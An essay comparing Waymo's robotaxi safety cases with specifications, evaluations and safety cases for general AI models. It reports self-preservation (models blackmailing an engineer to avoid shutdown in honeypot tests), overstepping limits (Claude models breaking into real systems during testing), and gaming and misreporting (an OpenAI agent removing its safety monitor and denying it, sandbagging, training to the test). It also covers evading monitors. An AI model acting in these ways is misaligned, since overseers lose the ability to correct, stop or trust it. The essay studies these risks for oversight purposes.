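Positive risk balance also depends on what the cars replace. Koopman and Widen point out that public transport is much safer than driving, so robotaxis could increase total harm if they drew passengers away from it. Waymo replies that it would have to increase total traffic by more than 80% before crashes rose overall, which it considers unrealistic. That calculation understates Waymo's case. If its cars cause 18% as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers do, total harm falls as long as more than 18% of their miles, including empty ones,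 replace human driving. This is quite likely for a taxi service, but Waymo does not report that share alongside its crash data.

### Outcomes and conduct

Overall crash rates measure outcomes, but people also judge conduct, such as whether a car stopped for a school bus. Favarò and colleagues compare this contrast to the debate between utilitarianism, which judges an action by its consequences, and deontology, which judges it by principles. They consider it a "false choice" and think the apparent conflict is "naturally resolved through a more holistic approach to safety" that uses both kinds of measure. They add that they don't mean to dismiss the complexity of the moral questions.

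Using both kinds of measure is better than using one, because it reveals releases that rarely crash but often break the law, and releases that obey the law but crash too often. However, it does not determine whether to approve a release that does better on one measure and worse on the other. Suppose a new release would prevent ten injuries a year but illegally pass twelve more stopped school buses than the current one. If every criterion must be met, the board rejects the release and ten more people are injured. If a good result on one criterion can make up for a bad result on another, the board may approve the release and accept the illegal passes. Waymo has adopted neither rule in general, so the board has to choose each time whether to give priority to conduct or outcomes.

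Waymo also turns its standards for conduct partly into overall rates. A principle such as "do not pass a stopped school bus" applies on every occasion, but the criterion for road rules compares the number of violations with a target. Collision avoidance testing likewise lets good results in some scenarios compensate for bad results in others. Some use of rates is unavoidable, since no fleet will drive perfectly. But measuring violations can't settle the moral question of whether a violation is acceptable because it is rare, so someone still has to decide that.

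Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that "safer than a human driver" is a superficial standard, and that a company should also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people and avoid negligent driving by its software. Autonomous Vehicle International defines driving decisions as negligent if people would consider them reckless or unreasonable in a human driver. A driver who runs a red light and injures someone cannot excuse it by pointing to twenty years without an accident. Likewise, a fleet's good average does not excuse an unreasonable decision by one of its cars. A writer quoted by Schneier makes a similar comparison with medicine, saying that a company whose cancer drug kills a patient during a trial can't defend itself by saying that people die of cancer anyway.

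Waymo partly agrees. It says that its release process and safety case, not its crash record, are meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much a low crash rate can compensate for bad conduct. Koopman allows for "acceptably low rates" of negligent driving, but treats this as a separate limit, so a company can't make up for exceeding it by preventing crashes elsewhere.

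A crash near an elementary school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, shows the difference between judging a car by outcomes and judging it by reactions. A child ran into the road in front of a Waymo car, which braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, according to the company's account in Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026). The child had minor injuries, so the crash is a small addition to a very good record of outcomes with pedestrians. It may also count as a success when judged by the car's reaction, because the car lost most of its speed before the impact.

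Koopman's standard of a careful and competent driver raises a different question, which Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes as whether the car was driving cautiously enough for a chaotic school drop-off. If the car reacted in half a second and braked at 7 m/s², the child appeared about 7.4 m ahead, and a car traveling at 16 mph could have stopped in that distance. The reaction time and braking rate are assumptions, but any plausible values imply that driving modestly slower beforehand would have prevented the impact. A comparison with NIEON that started when the child appeared would not test whether the car's earlier speed was cautious enough.

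The strongest reply to Koopman is that strict standards of conduct can lead to more deaths. Waymo's figures imply about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than with human drivers. If a regulator grounded a fleet that drove five million miles a week, and human drivers replaced every mile, there would be about 15 more injury crashes each week. This is a serious objection to grounding a fleet over a minor fault, but Koopman recommends "fine-grain regulatory control of risks", which could mean keeping the cars away from schools at drop-off time while the company fixes the problem. This would keep most of the fleet's benefit without exposing those children to the fault.

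Such limits would also address risk concentrated in particular places. Koopman and Widen write that 11 of the 74 incidents of robotaxi interference reported by San Francisco's fire department occurred around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The district has an unusually large number of emergency calls, which may explain much of the concentration. But its residents still face more than their share of the disruption, and a lower citywide crash rate doesn't compensate them for a late ambulance.

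### Who checks the argument

Everyone with a role in Waymo's release process works for Waymo. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, recognize that people writing a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it. To counter this, a team independent of the specialists responsible for the methods writes the case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. These checks should catch many honest mistakes but are less likely to help when the whole company is under pressure to expand.

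Outsiders can see only parts of such arguments. Aurora has published its argument tree without the evidence. The top claim is that the company's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. It divides into claims that they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy, and readers can see how each of these breaks down further. Waymo has published less of its argument's structure and more about how it makes the decision, including who approves a release and how it combines the results. Critics can use either company's publication to look for missing topics, but not to check whether a particular release met its targets.

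An auditor with confidential access could do this, and the new UN rules already require audits of a manufacturer's safety management. For a process like Waymo's, an auditor could check that the company set its targets before it saw the results, and ask what the board did with releases that missed some targets. The same rules require reports from the road, which would then show whether the predictions were accurate. If the company had predicted 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, it would expect 35 in the fleet's first 50 million miles. If the fleet had 70, the prediction method would be wrong, even if human drivers would have had more.

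The United States has no comparable federal check before release. Koopman and Widen note that the standards to which manufacturers certify their own vehicles mainly cover conventional features, not automated driving. In its investigations and recalls, NHTSA, the federal regulator, has historically looked for specific defects rather than weighing a vehicle's total harms and benefits. For example, one recall covered a driving automation system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. After the Santa Monica crash, NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation based on a single injury. In practice, NHTSA therefore judges conduct much as Koopman recommends, but only after something has gone wrong.

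In 2021 Waymo proposed that manufacturers certify their own safety cases as a first step toward regulation. This would at least commit a company to a written argument that a regulator could later hold against it. But it also fits Consumer Reports' warning that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". A company that sets its own targets, judges its own results and certifies its own argument could follow every step of Waymo's process and still approve an unsafe car.

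Checking the results afterward is also harder than it should be. Teoh and colleagues removed duplicates from 1,692 federal crash records to get 977 incidents, then had to read the descriptions to work out what had happened, a method they consider unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily. In a conference paper, Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) also criticize the lack of mileage in the public data. The IIHS researchers want NHTSA to require every company to report its miles by month and location. Until it does, a company with a much worse record than Waymo's can prevent outsiders from calculating its crash rate by not publishing its mileage.

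## What carries over to specifications and safety cases for general AI

Developers of general AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, also have to turn expectations into tests, but for a much wider range of tasks. People use the same model to write code, interpret a medical letter or plan a business. As an agent, it can also send emails and change files without anyone approving each step. People expect it to be honest, avoid harm and stop when told to.

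### Two ways to write down what a model should do

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

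The Spec also contains more specific principles, each with a level of authority. Root-level principles apply whatever anyone else tells the model. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and guidelines are weak defaults that context can override. This "chain of command" ranks instructions largely by who gave them, with OpenAI first, then the application's developer, then the user, whereas the driving rulebooks used at nuTonomy rank rules by their content. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the hierarchy and the strictest prohibitions essentially unchanged.

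Anthropic's equivalent for its model Claude is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes itself as a detailed description of the company's intentions for Claude's values and behavior and says that it plays a crucial role in training. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), an earlier version focused on explicit principles and guardrails, while the current one relies more on Claude's judgment in each situation.

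Mowshowitz sees the Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as a description of character and virtue. A tester can check whether a model followed a rule, but has to infer good character from many separate actions. An inspector would have similar trouble showing that a car was not "defensive and cautious". However, rules give little guidance in situations that nobody foresaw.

### From honesty to a score

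According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency in the new Spec mean being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

OpenAI published a way of testing such principles in March 2026, for the Spec as it stood before the reorganization. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, identify 225 important clauses and test them with 596 short conversations. To see what this involves, suppose a user shows the model a plan for a café that leaves out the rent. The user has already resigned from a job and asks only for a quick look. A test of whether the model flatters people would require at least six choices:

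1. *The duty.* Developers decide that honesty includes volunteering unwelcome information, as well as not stating falsehoods.
2. *The authority.* They decide whether the user can switch this duty off, for example by asking only for encouragement.
3. *The situation.* They choose an everyday text conversation. The published prompts leave out images, agents and users who try to trick the model.
4. *The rubric.* They write a short note on what counts as compliance. If it requires only that the response mention the rent, three paragraphs of praise with the rent in the last line will pass.
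5. *The grader.* They have another model, GPT-5 Thinking, read the Spec, the conversation and the rubric, and give a score from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the median counts.
6. *The pass mark.* They count 6 and 7 as compliant. Scores of 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 are therefore a pass, although two of the five gradings were below the mark.

The café test is invented, but the scoring procedure is OpenAI's. At least one researcher reviewed each prompt. The team also wrote sample responses, had people label them as compliant or not, and checked whether the grader's labels matched when it used the rubric.

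GPT-4o complied in 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The improvement since GPT-4o is too large to be due to chance, although Guo and Wolfe note that some improvement is expected because the Spec changed after OpenAI trained the older models. The difference between the last two scores is smaller than the uncertainty of about 2.5 percentage points on each. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the responses, so it may have favored those that resembled its own.

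Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't weight the tests by importance or by how often the situations arise. In one test, the developer has told the model to answer with a single haiku and the user asks for three. Writing all three lowers the score as much as lying about a medicine would. Each clause also has only two or three prompts on average. A model that flattered users in half of all conversations would still pass three tests for flattery one time in eight.

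A more basic problem is that honesty depends on what a speaker believes, and the grader can read only what the model writes. A model that didn't notice the missing rent would give the same failing response as one that noticed it and kept quiet, but the first would need better reasoning and the second better honesty. Developers can sometimes tell the difference from the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) warns that this is becoming less reliable. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is therefore working on monitors that read a model's internal activity.

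The choice of test situations matters too. According to Constantin, a week before the October update OpenAI reported that one of the company's agents took out a safety monitor and afterward denied it. The agent was plainly untruthful about its own actions, but the published prompts could not have detected this because they contain no agent tasks. OpenAI tests agents separately and internally. It also concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

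Mowshowitz criticizes many of the Spec's new examples for having obvious answers, which don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The café plan has the same fault. In a harder test, a user would ask whether calling an ambulance sooner would have saved their father, when it probably would have. Amanda Askell, a lead author of Anthropic's constitution, told Axios that saying something hard to hear can show care for a person, as long as it isn't harsh. Even a tester who agrees would have to decide how direct the answer must be to pass.

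### Training on the test

A score also loses much of its meaning if developers train a model on the kind of case they test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic had found earlier that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional ethical dilemmas to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues used three such tests, called honeypots because they offer the model an unethical way to reach its goal, and counted how often the model took it. The tests involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

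They then trained versions of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on different sets of conversations. The amounts are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Additional training | Amount | Took the bait |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI in a similar honeypot refuses the bait | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
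| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 1% |
| The same advice, without a final revision | About 3 million | 19% |

Examples of good behavior alone made little difference, even though each showed an AI resisting a temptation much like those in the test. Adding the reasons for the behavior worked far better. Conversations in which an AI gave advice worked as well as the largest honeypot set with about 1/28 as much data, although the user, not the AI, had to make the ethical decision. These conversations worked only because Claude had revised each answer to match the relevant part of the constitution.

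The researchers also ran automated audits, which look for a wider range of misbehavior. Training on honeypots did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice misbehaved least overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a product that Anthropic had trained on artificial honeypots, showed a similar pattern. It hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on near-copies of a test is risky because it hides a problem without solving much of it. A car company would make the same mistake if it adjusted its software until the car always stopped for one particular dummy.

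In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, so the model must have applied something more general. In related experiments, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning (trial-and-error learning from rewards).

This is good evidence that some training carries over to new situations, but the experiments used smaller or older models, and Anthropic designed both the training and the audits. The researchers acknowledge that Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the honeypots does not guarantee safety.

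Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less encouraging in December 2026. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. In the May results, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in a version of the sabotage test that gave the AI a name other than Claude. Both accounts can be true, because a method can generalize better than its alternatives and still not generalize far enough.

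Both accounts give reasons to keep some tests out of training. This is becoming more important because AI can now do the training. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, including deception and privacy violations. It succeeded with all ten without making the models less capable. If software can raise almost any score it is given, a high score on a known benchmark is weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

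### Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability

Test results become part of a safety case when developers use them to support a claim about risk. A common argument is that a model cannot cause a certain harm because it lacks the ability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a template for making this argument about cyberattacks. The template has the same structure of claims, arguments and evidence as safety cases for cars.

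Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot break into a company's network on its own. The argument might have four supporting claims:

- Experts have identified the steps that a successful attack requires.
- The test tasks represent those steps and are easier than a real attack.
- The testers gave the model good tools and instructions, so they saw the best it could do.
- The model failed the tasks.

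Each claim needs its own evidence, and the last one is the easiest to support. The third is hard to support because someone may later find a better way to prompt the model or train it further. A model that recognizes a test might also do worse on purpose.

Even the last claim is weaker than it sounds. If the model fails all 50 attempts at a task, the developer can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 6%. An attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

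P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that 10,000 attempts have less than a 10% chance of producing a single success, a developer would need about 285,000 test attempts with no successes. The test tasks should therefore be easier than a real attack. A model that can't do the easier task probably can't carry out the attack, and developers can argue this without hundreds of thousands of runs.

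An argument that a model lacks an ability also stops holding as models improve. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security testing (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The models were running without their usual safeguards, but an argument about ability has to hold without them, so Anthropic could hardly claim now that those models were unable to break into a network.

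A similar argument about AI that automates AI research has led to a dispute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, examined what Anthropic had written about this risk in August 2026. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning threshold is useful only if models cross it before they become dangerous. But the disagreement shows that developers and reviewers can look at the same evidence and differ about whether a model has reached a threshold the developer wrote.

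### Why older safety cases are not enough

Lee and colleagues doubt that the traditional method is sufficient for general AI. They trace some of the templates for AI safety cases back to work on autonomous vehicles, but they compare AI mainly with aircraft, railways and nuclear power, where engineers design a system to a specification and then look for ways it could fail. AI developers instead train a model and then discover what it can do. They often have no certified system to compare it with, and if a company builds on another company's model, the supplier may change it after the safety case is finished.

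They still support using safety cases. They acknowledge that older safety cases already handle probabilities, human operators and changing conditions, and propose reusable patterns for the parts that are new. They also want software to update the case after each round of testing so that it describes the current model. The same objections help show which methods from driving can be used for general AI.

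### A bounded domain

The closest AI counterpart of an operational design domain is a limit on who may use a model, which tools it can use and which tasks it may perform. A developer can also limit the scope of the safety argument. According to METR's review, Anthropic claimed that its 2025 pilot risk report also covered future models, but only within a "specified scope of applicability".

These limits work best for narrow products. A model that only sorts invoices and has no internet access has something close to an operational design domain, but a general chatbot does not, because users can type anything. Lee and colleagues also point out that a model's behavior and risks change with the prompt and the surrounding software.

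The developers may also be wrong about where the boundary is. In the three incidents that Anthropic reported, the models reached the internet because an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. A car's sensors can detect that snow has begun to fall, but a model inside a test may have no reliable way to tell whether the computer it is attacking is real. A root-level rule in OpenAI's new Spec, quoted by Mowshowitz, requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real even if the task looks like a simulation, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise. The rule is sensible, but it relies on the model's behavior to make up for a boundary that people failed to secure.

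### A reference performer

For a general model, the equivalent of the careful and competent driver is a careful professional. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI wants models to show care by following relevant professional norms and doing work people can rely on. A tester could ask a pharmacist what a good answer about a drug interaction would contain, then compare the model's answer with the pharmacist's description.

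The comparison is useful where a profession has clear standards, but elsewhere the benchmark itself may be poor. Lee and colleagues observe that developers often argue that an AI system is "no worse than baseline" when nobody has formally certified the baseline, which may be a group of people or an older program. Their case study is a system that helps a government evaluate tenders. If such a system agreed with officials on 90% of bids, that figure wouldn't show who was right about the other 10%, or whether the system and the officials shared a prejudice against small firms when they agreed.

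Some tasks have no human counterpart. No professional advises millions of people at once, so no professional standard covers the effect of giving all of them the same slightly biased advice. The British concern that automated cars could be consistently wrong in certain situations applies more strongly here.

### A formula with stated assumptions

Honesty and harmlessness have no formula like that of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), because there are no agreed quantities from which to calculate them. Lee and colleagues include formal methods among possible kinds of evidence, but argue that safety arguments based on tracing every step through a system can't fully apply to large neural networks, whose workings nobody can yet explain in causal terms. Interpretability research might eventually change this, but Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has shifted its priorities from fully understanding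 a model's mechanisms toward work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

Stating assumptions carries over better than the formula. IEEE 2846 lists the assumptions that car developers must make about other road users. Similarly, a regulator could require a developer who argues that a model can't break into networks to state how many attempts they assume an attacker makes, which tools the attacker has and whether the attacker can retrain the model. The formula for repeated attempts then shows how much the conclusion depends on each number. Like RSS, the formula is reliable only if its inputs are. For example, it assumes that attempts are independent, but an attacker learns from each failure.

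### A fallback state

A model that cannot or should not continue can refuse, ask a question, hand the task back or stop. Mowshowitz describes passages in the new Model Spec that encourage the model to seek clarification when needed and to support attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down. The blackmail honeypot is partly a test of whether a model accepts being switched off.

Stopping isn't always safe, as the various minimal risk conditions for cars show. Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's records to a new database and deletes each old record before it has checked the new one. If someone stops it halfway, patients' records may be missing. Developers can reduce this risk by having the agent copy and check everything before it deletes anything, so it can stop at any point without losing data. Refusing a request can also do harm, for instance when someone urgently needs medical information.

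A car can have a braking system that works independently of its planning software. An agent with access to its own monitor can interfere with this kind of fallback, as the OpenAI agent did when it removed one. An instruction to accept shutdown is therefore weak evidence of safety unless people can also stop the agent without its cooperation. After the stop, people need to find out what happened, and the agent's own account may be false. Investigators of the Cruise crash couldn't simply trust the company's statements either, but they could compare them with video.

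### Field rates with known exposure

A count of AI incidents is hard to interpret without a measure of use, like the mileage that Waymo publishes. Three break-ins in 300 comparable test runs would be a rate of 1%, while three in three million would be a rate of one in a million.

AI companies can count conversations or agent tasks, but choosing the unit is harder than it is for driving. A mile past a school is more dangerous than a mile on an empty road, but the difference in risk between a request for a recipe and a request about an overdose is larger. Many AI failures also leave no visible damage. A crash dents the car and often leads to a police report, while a user who believes a false answer may never find out that it was false.

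The rates can also change suddenly. If someone publishes a method for getting around a model's safeguards, thousands of people can use it the same day, so the failures are correlated, as Waymo's requests for help were during the San Francisco blackout. The supplier can also replace the model. Lee and colleagues list operational data as one kind of evidence, but a hospital with a year of this data may learn little from it about the version it receives next month.

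Comparable exposure figures would still be useful. If a company published the number of agent tasks each month, broken down by task type and model version, outsiders could tell whether a rise in incidents came from a higher incident rate or from more use.

### Assessors inside the companies

People outside a company cannot check most of these arguments from published material. The evaluation group Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders learn too little by testing only the final version of a model shortly before release. Some of the most serious risks arise earlier, when the company uses the model internally, and many depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test.

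In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. It also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

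The first results show how much redactions can matter. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot judge whether they would have chosen METR's.

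This is still better than a company reviewing itself. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version to reflect the changes anticipated in METR's updated review.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the arrangement as a pilot. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the program appears much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and the value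 of their investigations, but agrees that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's promise.

A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors during training, testing and internal use. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. A report that it found no such signs would mean little unless readers knew where it was allowed to look.

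Transluce's task is the closest to the problem of turning honesty into a score. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests themselves, not only their results. The review is meant to find out how well the tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without achieving the task's purpose. If the reviewers found that the tests missed agents that lie about their own actions, OpenAI would have the evidence it needed to improve the tests. However, the arrangement is voluntary. Under the UN rules for cars, an authority that rejects a manufacturer's argument can refuse approval, whereas Transluce can only publish its criticism and leave the decision to OpenAI.
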